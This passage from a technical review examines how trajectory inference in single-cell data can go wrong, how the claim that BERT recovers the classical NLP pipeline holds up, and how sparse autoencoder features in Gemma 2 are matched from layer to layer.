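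Street and colleagues simulated 1,200 data sets with two lineages, and Monocle 2 found four or more lineages in 80.3% of them. It found more false lineages as the number of cells grew, and above 360 cells it never found the correct number. On the olfactory cells, however, it found too few. Whether a method finds too many or too few lineages in one kind of data is therefore a poor guide to which error it will make in another.

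Their accuracy score also favoured methods that returned many lineages. For each true lineage, it counted only the best match among all the inferred ones, so a method with nine lineages had nine chances to match each true one. The team acknowledged this bias and said that Monocle 2 and diffusion pseudotime seemed to benefit most. The same problem arises in a network if a researcher searches thousands of SAE features for the best match to one feature in an earlier layer. With so many candidates, the best match can look good by chance.

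### Similar cells can have different ancestors

All of these methods infer development from similarity, treating two cells with similar gene activity as probably close together on the path. But similarity may not match ancestry, meaning which cell divided to produce which. *Cell types as species* describes how a tree of cell divisions and a map of gene activity may have the same shape or conflict, for example when a cell from one branch of the tree moves into the state typical of another.

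Such convergence is common in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Packer (2019) found that most distinct lineages that produce the same type of cell end up with the same pattern of gene activity. Similarity can also suggest false lineage relationships in mammals. *Systematic reconstruction of cellular trajectories across mouse embryogenesis* links cell types across time by similarity, and most of the strong links agree with known lineages. But it also links some epithelial tissues from different germ layers, the basic layers of the early embryo. The paper attributes these links to convergence rather than shared ancestry.

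Forrow and Schiebinger (2021), in *LineageOT is a unified framework for lineage tracing and trajectory inference*, used simulations to show when this matters. They compared two methods for connecting cells sampled at an early time to different cells sampled later. Waddington-OT uses only gene activity. It connects the cells by optimal transport, which minimises the total distance travelled, with some allowance for randomness. LineageOT also uses a family tree of the later cells. It estimates what each later cell's ancestor looked like by averaging the cell with its relatives, giving close relatives more weight, and then connects these estimated ancestors to the early cells by optimal transport.

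The simulations provide the true connections, so Forrow and Schiebinger could measure errors in both directions. The ancestor error is

$$\mathcal{L}^{A}(\gamma)=\sum_j W_2^2\left(\gamma^{*}_{:,j},\gamma_{:,j}\right)$$

$\gamma^{*}_{:,j}$ is the true distribution of later cell $j$'s ancestors among the early cells, and $\gamma_{:,j}$ is the predicted one. $W_2^2$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two, here calculated from average squared distances. The descendant error compares the true and predicted distributions of each early cell's descendants in the same way.

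Both are necessary because a method can predict where cells are going very well and still be wrong about where they came from. For example, two early groups of cells might be at positions 0 and 10, with descendants that all converge on position 5. For a later cell whose true ancestor was at 0, a method that uses only similarity cannot tell the two origins apart, so it might give each a probability of one half. Its ancestor error for this cell is then ½ × 0² + ½ × 10² = 50. Its descendant error is close to zero, because all the later cells it could assign to an early cell are near 5.

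| Simulated process | Effect of adding the family tree |
|---|---|
| One group splits into two | Little difference, because similarity already works well |
| Two groups each split, and one branch from each merges | Much better ancestor prediction and slightly better descendant prediction |
| Two groups merge into one | Much better ancestor prediction and no loss in descendant prediction |
| Two groups split, and some descendants move closer to the other group's early cells | Much better prediction in both directions |

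In the last case, Waddington-OT connected whole clusters to the wrong ancestors. Sampling the cells more often could correct this by shortening each step. It would not be enough where branches merge, because once the cells are alike, their current state no longer identifies their origin.

LineageOT still improved the results for merging branches when its family tree contained errors. However, the merged populations must still differ in some way. If they became identical, the tree could separate the cells into two families, but nothing in the data would connect either family to its early group.

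The same distinction applies to networks. If two features in early layers lead to similar directions at layer 10, a rule that matches directions may assign the layer 10 features to the wrong sources. Testing the match on layer 10 alone would not expose the mistake.

### Recording ancestry with barcodes

Biologists can record ancestry by giving cells a barcode, a stretch of DNA that their descendants inherit. *Decoding cell fate* distinguishes static barcodes from mutable ones. A static barcode stays the same, so it identifies a clone (all the descendants of one marked cell) but not the order of divisions within it. A mutable barcode changes over time, usually because the gene-editing system CRISPR-Cas9 keeps altering it. If one cell acquires an edit, all its descendants inherit that edit. Some of them later acquire a second edit, which marks a smaller family within the first. Software can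 reconstruct a tree of divisions from these nested patterns.

The barcode record of how cells are related is often incomplete. *LinRace* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a mouse embryo data set with 19,019 cells but only 2,788 different barcodes. About 86% of the cells share their barcode with at least two others, and the barcodes cannot show how the cells that share one are related. The barcodes in that experiment had only 18 editable sites, some edits delete several sites at once, and sequencing misses some barcodes. Unrelated cells can also get the same barcode by chance.

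Pan and colleagues fill the gaps with gene activity. They use Slingshot to infer how cell states follow one another, then choose the divisions that best fit those states. This improved their trees on simulated data. But a tree built this way is not independent evidence about trajectories, and scoring Slingshot against it would partly compare Slingshot with itself. They also point out that an earlier tool, LinTIMaT, relied on the assumption that similar cells are close relatives. On synthetic data, it did not perform better than tools that used only barcodes.

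*C. elegans* avoids most of these problems because biologists already know its entire lineage, which is the same in every embryo. *High-throughput dense reconstruction of cell lineages* recommends validating new tracing methods on well-understood systems like this. Forrow and Schiebinger used Packer's worm data and divided cells from 130 to 450 minutes after fertilisation into six time points. They compared each method's connections with the known ancestry of 5,123 cells that had complete lineage labels. LineageOT had lower ancestor and descendant errors than Waddington-OT at all reasonable settings. Two other ways of handling incomplete labels gave broadly similar results.

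This test is not fully independent, because the same labels supplied both LineageOT's family tree and the reference answer. The worm's lineage is certain, but each sequenced cell's position in it is not, because the original researchers assigned positions using marker genes and maps of gene activity. Forrow and Schiebinger argue that labels based on gene activity probably put LineageOT at a disadvantage, since they may fail to separate the converging cells that it handles best. That is plausible, but the result mainly shows that LineageOT makes good use of ancestry when it is given the correct one.

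### What a snapshot cannot determine

Better algorithms cannot remove all of this uncertainty. Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, show that many different processes can produce exactly the same snapshot, even with perfect measurements. They start from an equation for the number of cells in each state:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t}=-\nabla(cv)+Rc$$

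Here $c$ is the density of cells in a given state, $v$ is their average velocity through the space of states, and $R$ is the rate at which cells appear there minus the rate at which they disappear. Cells can appear by dividing or by entering the tissue, and disappear by dying or leaving. Under this equation, the number of cells in a state changes only when cells move into or out of that state, appear, or disappear. The researcher can measure $c$ from a snapshot, but cannot calculate $v$, the quantity of interest, without knowing or assuming $R$.

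A small example shows why that assumption matters. Suppose a tissue has three states in a row, A, B and C, and each always contains 100 cells. Those counts are consistent with four different trajectories. If new cells appear at A and disappear at C, the trajectory is a line from A to C. If they appear at C and disappear at A, the line runs from C to A. If they appear at B and disappear at both ends, the trajectory forks at B. If they appear at both ends and disappear at B, two branches merge at B.

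Weinreb and colleagues identify three further ambiguities. The average velocity doesn't determine how individual cells move. A net flow of ten cells an hour from A to B could be ten moving forward and none moving back, or 110 moving forward and 100 moving back. Cells moving in a cycle can produce the same snapshot as cells fluctuating at random. And cells that look identical may have different futures because of something the experiment didn't measure, such as how their DNA is packaged.

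Population balance analysis gets a unique answer by making explicit assumptions. It assumes that a cell's measured state contains everything relevant to its future and that there are no cycles, and the user supplies the rates of entry and exit and the amount of randomness. In a simulation with one fork, its predictions of cells' fates and order both correlated with the truth at above 0.96 when these inputs were correct. When the inputs were wrong by a factor of five, the correlation stayed above 0.93 for order but could fall to about 0.77 for fates. When the simulated genes oscillated before cells committed to a fate, the method could not predict the fates of uncommitted cells at all.

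The method did better on 3,803 real blood progenitor cells from mice. Its predictions correlated at 0.91 with the fates measured in earlier experiments. That figure excludes one population, for which the method disagreed with the original experiment but agreed with more recent ones. The newer results are a reason to exclude it, but leaving out the main disagreement also makes the method look more accurate.

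Most of these ambiguities disappear in a network, but unmeasured information is still a problem. If a probe reads only the token "fail", two sentences might look identical at layer 5 and differ at layer 10 because attention has brought in information from another token.

Researchers can use barcodes to test for such hidden information in cells. Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020), in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*, followed clones over time as they formed blood cells. Measuring a cell destroys it, so researchers can't measure the same cell again later. But as Forrow and Schiebinger explain, blood cells grow in suspension, so researchers can separate the daughters of one cell and measure them at different times. If the sisters are alike when they separate, the one measured early shows what the other was like at that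 time.

Clones can also be used to measure bias towards one fate. *Decoding cell fate* describes a common measure, which compares the share of a clone's cells that adopt its most common fate with how common that fate is overall. If two fates are equally common, all the cells in a ten-cell clone would share a fate by chance in only about one in 500 clones. If cells with the same early gene activity nevertheless belong to clones with consistently different fates, the measured state is incomplete, and no method that uses only that state could predict the difference. This may partly explain why even the best method in the FIERCE comparison did only moderately well on real blood cells.

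### A merger that other methods missed

*Exploratory trajectory inference reveals convergent lineages for CD8 T cells* shows how assumptions about endpoints can hide a merger in real data. During a long infection, some of these immune cells become "exhausted" and lose much of their function, while others remain similar to memory cells. The study's first analysis simulated paths towards two endpoints, one for each type of cell, and found a fork. A second analysis simulated 1,000 paths without fixed endpoints and sorted them into clusters. With two clusters, both ended at the exhausted cells, but one passed through the memory-like state first. Slingshot and Monocle did not find this merger.

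The researchers tested the result by moving cells between mice. Five days after infection, they sorted cells into exhausted, memory-like and uncommitted groups, and transferred each group to other mice at the same stage of infection. A week later, the exhausted cells were still exhausted, while the memory-like cells had produced both types. This is strong evidence that the route exists, but it doesn't show that any single memory-like cell can produce both types, since the sorted group may have been a mixture. Finding out would require barcodes. Earlier research had also reported this route, so the researchers knew what to look for.

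The number of lineages was less certain. The team could get anywhere from two to six by changing a threshold. With three lineages, one was based on only 81 of the 1,000 paths. The team preferred two because those lineages were the most stable and best separated. On simulated data, the same automatic selection method found the correct number for every shape except a cycle, where it returned three lineages instead of one.

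### Cells with nothing to find

The same study ran its method on a negative control, mature immune cells from blood that do not develop into one another. The method still returned trajectories. The researchers argue that a careful user would have rejected them because of two warning signs. First, most cells had some probability of being a start or an end, whereas in the T-cell data only a few had a high probability of either. Second, the procedure that chooses the length of the simulated paths did not converge, even with a threshold ten times as loose.

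These signs are useful but need testing on more data. The simulated cycle was a real process, but the spread of its endpoints fell between that of the T cells and that of the negative control, so a strict cut-off on spread could reject genuine trajectories.

In the earlier example where Slingshot drew a path through four unrelated clusters, *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* simulated each cluster separately, so there was certainly no development between them. The real blood sample has realistic noise, but its use as a control depends on what biologists know about the cells. It is a control for the claim that one cell type turns into another, but not for the claim that two types have a common origin, because the cells share ancestors in the bone marrow.

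No single check catches all of these errors. The table below matches each one with a check that can expose it.

| Failure | Typical cause | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| False branch | Noise, uneven sampling, too many clusters or a poor distance measure | Repeat the analysis on subsamples and on simulated data with a single line |
| Missed branch | Too few clusters, or a limit on the number of lineages | Vary the settings and test on simulated data with a known fork |
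| Transitional state taken for an endpoint | A gap in sampling, or a user-set number of lineages | Follow the cells' descendants with barcodes or transfer experiments |
| Missed merger | A method that returns only trees, or endpoints fixed in advance | Test on known mergers, then trace real cells forward |
| Wrong ancestor | Similarity treated as ancestry | Measure ancestor error against barcodes or a known lineage |
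| Wrong direction | A mistaken starting point, or wrong rates of entry and exit | Sample at several times and vary the assumed rates |
| Different futures from one apparent state | Relevant information that the experiment did not measure | Compare the fates of sister cells |
| Trajectory where none exists | A method that always returns a path | Run many negative controls and count the false alarms |

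## The claim that BERT processes language in the classical order

One of the best-known claims about order across layers concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in a text and, unlike GPT-2, can use the words on both sides. Before such models, natural language processing (NLP) software often analysed text in a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next worked out the grammar, and later ones identified names, decided who did what to whom, and found phrases that refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that these tasks appear across BERT's layers in the same order, although nobody had trained it to follow one.

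*What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (2019) made a similar claim in broader terms, that BERT captures surface features in its bottom layers, syntax in its middle layers and semantics in its top layers.

### Edge probing and two averages

Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, which turns every task into labelling one or two stretches of text. Given "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", a probe might receive the vectors for "Pierre Vinken" and have to label them as a person. For semantic roles, it would receive the vectors for "join" and "the board" and have to label the board as the thing joined. Training changes only the probe's weights and leaves BERT's fixed.

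The probe does not read a single layer. It receives a mixture of all of them, and learns how much weight to give each:

$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)},\qquad s=\text{softmax}(a)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for token $i$ at layer $\ell$, and layer 0 is the starting vector, before any context. The numbers in $a$ are learned, $\gamma$ sets the overall scale, and softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

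$$E_s[\ell]=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\,s^{(\ell)}$$

The other statistic comes from a series of probes. Probe $P^{(\ell)}$ can use layers 0 to $\ell$ only, so comparing it with the previous probe gives the gain from one more layer. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\text{Score}(P^{(\ell)})-\text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)}),\qquad E_\Delta[\ell]=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

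Tenney and colleagues reported these values for the 24-layer version of BERT:

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Constituents (phrases) | 3.79 | 13.06 |
| Dependencies (grammatical links between words) | 5.69 | 13.75 |
| Entities (kinds of name) | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Semantic roles | 6.54 | 13.63 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |
| Semantic proto-roles (e.g. whether a participant is aware) | 9.93 | 12.72 |
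| Relations between entities | 9.40 | 12.83 |

The expected layers follow the classical order closely, except that entities come before dependencies. The centres of gravity are much less clear. Equal weights on all 25 layers would give exactly 12, so a value of 12.72 or 12.83 may only mean that the probe weighted the layers almost equally.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found a correlation with the pipeline order of 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. Most of the disagreement comes from proto-roles and relations, which have no settled place in the classical pipeline. For the other six tasks, the centre of gravity has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the pipeline order. This supports the original claim, but only weakly, because the two tasks were dropped after the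 results were seen.

### The same average from different profiles

An average layer can also hide where the gains occur. Suppose two probes on a 12-layer model each gain 20 points over the baseline, as follows:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Task B | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

For A the calculation is (5 × 5 + 6 × 10 + 7 × 5)/20 = 6, and for B it is (1 × 10 + 11 × 10)/20 = 6. Both results are 6, but task A develops around layer 6 while task B gains nothing there.

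BERT's profiles look more like B than the averages suggest. Niu and colleagues point out that all eight tasks have their largest gain in the first four layers, and six of them in the first. A task that gains 12 points at layer 1 and 8 at layer 22 would have an expected layer of 9.4, the same as the published value for relations. If the birth layer is the layer with the largest gain, six of the eight tasks have the same birth layer.

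A flat profile also raises the expected layer. Gains spread evenly over 24 layers give an expected layer of 12.5, so a task can appear "later" than parts of speech just because its gains are more spread out. Niu and colleagues found that the later a task comes in the classical pipeline, the flatter its profile, with a correlation of −0.869 between pipeline position and distance from a flat profile. The expected layers may therefore differ because BERT finishes easy tasks early and keeps improving on hard ones, which is a difference in depth but not a sequence of stages.

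Adding a layer sometimes makes the probe worse, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to overfitting on distracting features. These negative gains can put the expected layer, an average weighted by gain, at a layer where no gain took place. For example, a task that gains 10 points at layer 2 and loses 2 at layer 10 has an expected layer of (20 − 20)/8 = 0.

Niu and colleagues object to averaging layer numbers because the steps between layers may not be equal. This seems too strict. Their own correlation treats the steps of the pipeline as equal, and a rank correlation, which doesn't assume equal steps, is still 0.90 for the expected layer. The hidden profiles are a more serious problem.

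### How the choice of examples changes the order

The order also depends on which sentences a researcher uses. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced the original findings but disputed their interpretation. It examined context length, the distance between the first and last tokens that a label covers. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as longer examples were included. A task might therefore seem to be processed in later layers only because its examples are long.

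A difference in example length can reverse the order of two tasks, as an invented case shows. Suppose entities have an expected layer of 3 in short examples and 6 in long ones, while dependencies have 2 and 5. Dependencies come first in both groups. But if 90% of the entity examples are short and 90% of the dependency examples are long, the averages are 3.3 for entities and 4.7 for dependencies, which puts entities first.

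Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern with these two tasks in the 12-layer BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities within every range of lengths, yet a suitable mix of lengths put entities first. By choosing the mix freely for seven tasks, they could get 196 different rankings.

That number does limited damage to the claim, because seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings and even extreme choices of examples could not produce about 96% of them. Controlling for length also puts dependencies before entities, as in the classical order, which removes the main exception in the original results. But a single ranking of the tasks means little unless the researcher has matched the examples for length.

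### A probe that also looks at tokens and seeds

Niu and colleagues built a new probe, GridLoc, because the original mixing weights are the same for every sentence. GridLoc first weights the tokens within each layer and combines them into one vector per layer. It then weights the layers separately for each sentence, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. The team ran it on the 12-layer BERT with ten tasks, 20 random seeds and 30 rounds of training per seed, which gave 600 measurements for each task.

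They labelled the tasks as surface, syntactic or semantic and compared this order with the layer where each task scored highest. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was 0.503 for all ten tasks but 0.134 without the two surface tasks. Those two, sentence length and the presence of particular words, scored highest in low layers, while the best layers for the syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped.

The results also varied between seeds. When the task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, the layer at which a sentence peaked had a standard deviation of 2.16 with one seed, and a cluster of sentences peaked at layer 12. With another seed, the standard deviation was 0.78 and the cluster was gone. BERT was identical in both runs, so the change came from the probe. The variation is a good reason to distrust any single run, but it doesn't show that BERT itself lacks an order.

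Token positions were much more stable. GridLoc used the verb to detect tense in nearly every layer, and it used the subject to detect whether the subject was plural. The exception was tree depth, the number of levels in a sentence's grammatical structure. To detect it, the probe relied on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average and on nouns at layer 7.3. The classical pipeline identifies both in the same stage, as parts of speech, but the probe relied on them about four layers apart.

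Niu and colleagues concluded that BERT did not rediscover the pipeline "in a naïve, architectural sense". They argued that the data were equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

However, three of GridLoc's five semantic tasks are tense, subject number and object number, which the team agrees are arguably grammatical. If the labels do not separate syntax from semantics, there is little reason to expect the results to separate them by layer. GridLoc also did not use the original study's eight tasks, so it is stronger evidence against the broad order of surface, syntax and semantics than against the specific order from parts of speech to coreference.

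### Whether a probe reads a property or learns it

All of these results depend on probes, and a powerful probe may learn a task that BERT has not done. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a check. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be category 7 and "run" always category 2. No language model has a reason to represent such labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

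$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

On parts of speech, simple linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer perceptrons and more selective.

Control tasks of this kind also have limits. Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task, so a probe can solve the control by memorising words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the control, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, even though other tests suggested it was the most selective probe in the comparison.

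These problems matter particularly for claims about depth. Li and Subramani, in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), probed 25 models and found that a word's identity is prominent in early layers and harder to read in later ones. A control task based on word identity should therefore become harder with depth, so selectivity could rise from layer to layer even if the model represented parts of speech equally well throughout.

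*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the representations, as an alternative to probe accuracy. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse, even if its final accuracy is high.

The expected layer is calculated from each probe's gain over the previous one, which subtracts most of what a probe could learn from the starting word vectors alone. However, it does not show whether BERT uses the information that the probes find. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) illustrates the difference between encoding information and using it in a recent model. On a test of syntax, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 0.573 in its behaviour, while a probe on its activations scored 0.812.

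Researchers now also adapt control tasks to other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often at early positions, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. Shuffling labels within each context length would suit the BERT tasks.

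### An average tendency and a pipeline

Tenney and colleagues can still defend the claim that, on average, BERT needs more layers for coreference than for parts of speech. Slobodkin's team reproduced the underlying result. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT’s Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) had BERT predict masked words from each layer, which avoids the worry that a probe learned the task. They found layer-wise localisation similar to that in the probing studies, although the layers differed between kinds of word.

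Calling BERT a pipeline is a much stronger claim, because each stage must then supply the next. The original study contains evidence against this in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes' prediction for the semantic role of "toronto" settled by layer 2 or 3, but the predicted type changed from a place to an organisation between layers 3 and 7. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as an ordinary noun and a date, then over the next few layers as part of a name, and then as an organisation. Tenney and colleagues said of these cases that high-level information can lead to revisions of low-level decisions.

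As with negation and sentiment in GPT-2, only ablation could show whether BERT relies on part-of-speech information to identify semantic roles. A fair test would compare the effect of removing that information with the effect of removing an equally large but irrelevant part of the activations.

### Retests in newer models

The average tendency has some support in newer models. *Echoes of BERT*, another version of Li and Subramani's research, reports that the classical order persists across 25 models and eight tasks. The abstract of *Model Internal Sleuthing* does not include that claim, but it does report that inflection (such as tense or plural endings) is readable throughout the network. It is not useful to ask which layer handles such a property.

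In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) tested a related order, from single objects to relations and analogies. In a 28-layer Llama model with 3 billion parameters, properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were clearest in layers 2–7. Relations between two objects peaked in layers 8–12, and four-part analogies in layers 10–15. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler and read the last token, the same information peaked in later layers. A later peak can therefore reflect distance in the text rather than a higher level of abstraction, as with context length in BERT.

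An 80-layer Llama model with 70 billion parameters did not follow the simple order. Relations and analogies each peaked in layers 12–16, declined, and peaked again in layers 25–33. Averaging the midpoints of those two peaks gives layer 21.5, in the dip between them. Bogdan attributes the double peak to scale, but the comparison involves only two models, and the larger one was also instruction-tuned.

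Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, found that some kinds of prompt, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, become readable at earlier layers than others in four instruction-tuned models. The models also differed in their late layers. The evidence is modest, with 215 prompts in 16 categories, or about 13 per category, and it concerns types of task rather than stages of grammar. *The Concept Allocation Zone* makes a separate claim about the order of concepts.

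Researchers still often cite the BERT result as settled background. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) starts from it and probes Llama 3 using both single layers and a learned mixture of layers. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes a hierarchy that mirrors the classical pipeline, but notes that models can revise earlier decisions. The evidence supports the classical order as a description of average depth in BERT and, more tentatively, in some newer models, but it does not establish that these models process a sentence in those stages.

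## Following sparse autoencoder features from layer to layer in Gemma 2

The BERT studies looked for properties that linguists had named in advance. With SAEs, researchers can instead ask which features a network has at each layer and which of them continue into the next. Much of this work uses Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model that Google released in 2024 along with Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs covering every layer. The Gemma Scope SAEs in the studies below have about 16,000 features each.

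*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) claims to trace how features in Gemma 2 2B first appear, persist and change by comparing their directions. Earlier researchers had linked features by when they fire, or by giving every feature exactly one partner. The matching rule matters because a feature counts as new only if the rule finds no predecessor for it.

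### Features that fire together

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, about six billion pairs in all. They used four measures. Pearson correlation compares how strongly two features fire, and Jaccard similarity compares which tokens they fire on. The other two have a direction, from an upstream feature $u$ to a downstream feature $d$:

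$$\text{sufficiency}=P(d\text{ active}\mid u\text{ active}),\qquad \text{necessity}=P(u\text{ active}\mid d\text{ active})$$

Suppose $u$ fires on 1,000 tokens about evidence of any kind, while $d$ fires on only 100 of those tokens, all about evidence in court. Necessity is 1 and sufficiency is 0.1, which suggests that $d$ is a specialised version of $u$. The team's blog post, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, reports a similar case, in which a layer 2 feature fires on "evidence" in many contexts and later features fire on the word in mutually exclusive contexts.

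To count the features that appear and disappear between layers, Balcells and colleagues treated a feature as passing through if its correlation with some feature in the next layer was at least 0.95. A feature for "panic" passed from layer to layer near the start of the network. But more than half of all features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in later layers.

The threshold probably explains much of this turnover. In the example above, the correlation between the two on-off patterns is about $100/\sqrt{1000\times100}=0.32$, far below the threshold of 0.95, so the rule records a death and a birth where the necessity measure indicates specialisation. The team chose 0.95 by having a person judge whether pairs of features meant the same thing, based on descriptions written by GPT-3.5 that the team found were often inaccurate. A cut-off chosen that way can identify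 near-duplicates, but it is too strict for deciding that a feature has ended.

The team checked whether vanished features were still in the stream but missing from the next layer's SAE. It looked for each old feature's direction in the part of the stream that the next SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of it. This makes it unlikely that the next SAE simply missed the feature. The content could still survive within the reconstruction, spread over several new features, and the team itself suggests that features may split or merge.

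### One partner for every feature

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which needs only the SAEs' weights and no text. It assumes that two layers have much the same features in a different order, and looks for the reordering that brings them closest together:

$$P^{(A\to B)}=\arg\min_{P}\left\lVert W_{\text{dec}}^{(A)}-W_{\text{dec}}^{(B)}P\right\rVert^2$$

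The columns of each $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. The permutation matrix $P$ pairs each feature in layer $A$ with exactly one in layer $B$. The full method also compares the encoder weights used to compute each feature's activation, though comparing the directions alone worked about as well.

Before matching, the method "folds" each feature's threshold into its weights. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, feature $i$ switches on only when its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$. These thresholds rise with depth because the residual stream grows. Folding multiplies the feature's direction by $\theta_i$ and divides its reading weights by $\theta_i$, which leaves the SAE's output unchanged. A direction of length 1 with a threshold of 2 becomes a direction of length 2, so the comparison reflects a feature's usual size as well as its direction.

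Balagansky and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether the descriptions of matched features had the same meaning. Almost none did in the early layers, but the share rose after layer 10. For features starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers. The early failures may come partly from the SAEs, which had an average of 141, 59 and 125 active features per token at layers 2, 3 and 4. SAEs with more similar averages across layers gave better results. A burst of change in the early layers could therefore reflect differences between the SAEs.

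They also skipped a layer and rebuilt its output from the previous layer's matched features, which did little harm after layer 10. But in those later layers, passing on the previous layer's reconstruction without any matching worked about as well, so the result mostly shows that neighbouring layers are alike.

One-to-one matching between two dictionaries of the same size gives every feature a partner, even one that has disappeared by the later layer. Researchers can detect births and deaths only if they add a cut-off for poor matches, and they cannot detect one feature splitting into several. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not fit one-to-one matching.

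### The most similar direction

Laptev and colleagues drop the one-to-one requirement. They start with a feature at the output of layer $L$, whose direction $f$ has length 1, and look for its best match in three places: the residual stream before the layer ($R$), the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron, or MLP ($M$), and the output of its attention step ($A$). The score for each place is the highest cosine similarity with any feature there:

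$$s^{(P)}=\max_k\; f\cdot d_k^{(P)},\qquad P\in\{R,M,A\}$$

The three scores decide what the feature is called:

| Score with the earlier stream | Score with the MLP or attention | Label |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low for both | Carried over ("translated") |
| High | High for at least one | Processed |
| Low | High for at least one | Newborn |
| Low | Low for both | Unexplained |

Repeating the search backwards through the layers, and forwards where needed, gives a "flow graph" of the feature's history.

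The threshold for a high score differs between layers, and a feature's label can depend on it. In the team's main example, a layer 7 feature has a score of 0.82 with an MLP feature and 0.30 with the stream at layer 6. The team labels it "processed", but the same rules would make it "newborn" if 0.30 counts as low. When the team later chose features for steering the model, it cut its graphs wherever the score with the stream fell below 0.5.

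A cosine of 0.30 is well above chance, since the best of 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would have a cosine of only about 0.08. But moderate similarity is weak evidence of shared meaning. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) matched features between two SAEs at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature responded to medical words and the second to mathematical expressions and code.

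### The same event under three rules

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two features can point in exactly the same direction but never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion but point in perpendicular directions. This can happen even if both SAEs reconstruct their input perfectly.

They also work out the case where one feature in one SAE corresponds to several in another, all with the same direction but each active on different inputs. If there are two such features and each has half of the original's squared activation, the co-activation of each with the original is $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. They derive this for two SAEs at one layer, but the same arithmetic applies if the second SAE is one layer later and the stream has not changed. The three rules would then give three different histories, as the third row below shows.

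| What happens between layers 10 and 11 | Correlation of at least 0.95 | One-to-one matching | Highest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Link | Link | Link |
| The direction rotates but the feature fires on the same tokens | Link | Possibly the wrong partner | Newborn, unexplained or linked to the wrong predecessor |
| Two features share the old direction and divide its tokens between them | One death and two births | One link, and an unrelated partner for the other | Both linked to the old feature |
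| The feature ends | Death | An unrelated partner | No strong link back to it |

The highest-cosine rule can also confuse features that converge, as similarity-based methods do with cells.

### One dictionary for all layers

Researchers can avoid matching features between layers by training one dictionary on several layers. Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE treats the activations from each layer as separate training examples, so each feature has the same direction at every layer. For a given token, its features were often active at only one layer. To test whether rotation explains this, the team applied a learned transformation to each layer of several Pythia models (a family of small open models) to make the layers' representations more comparable. The pattern remained, which counts against rotation, at least of a kind that those transformations can undo.

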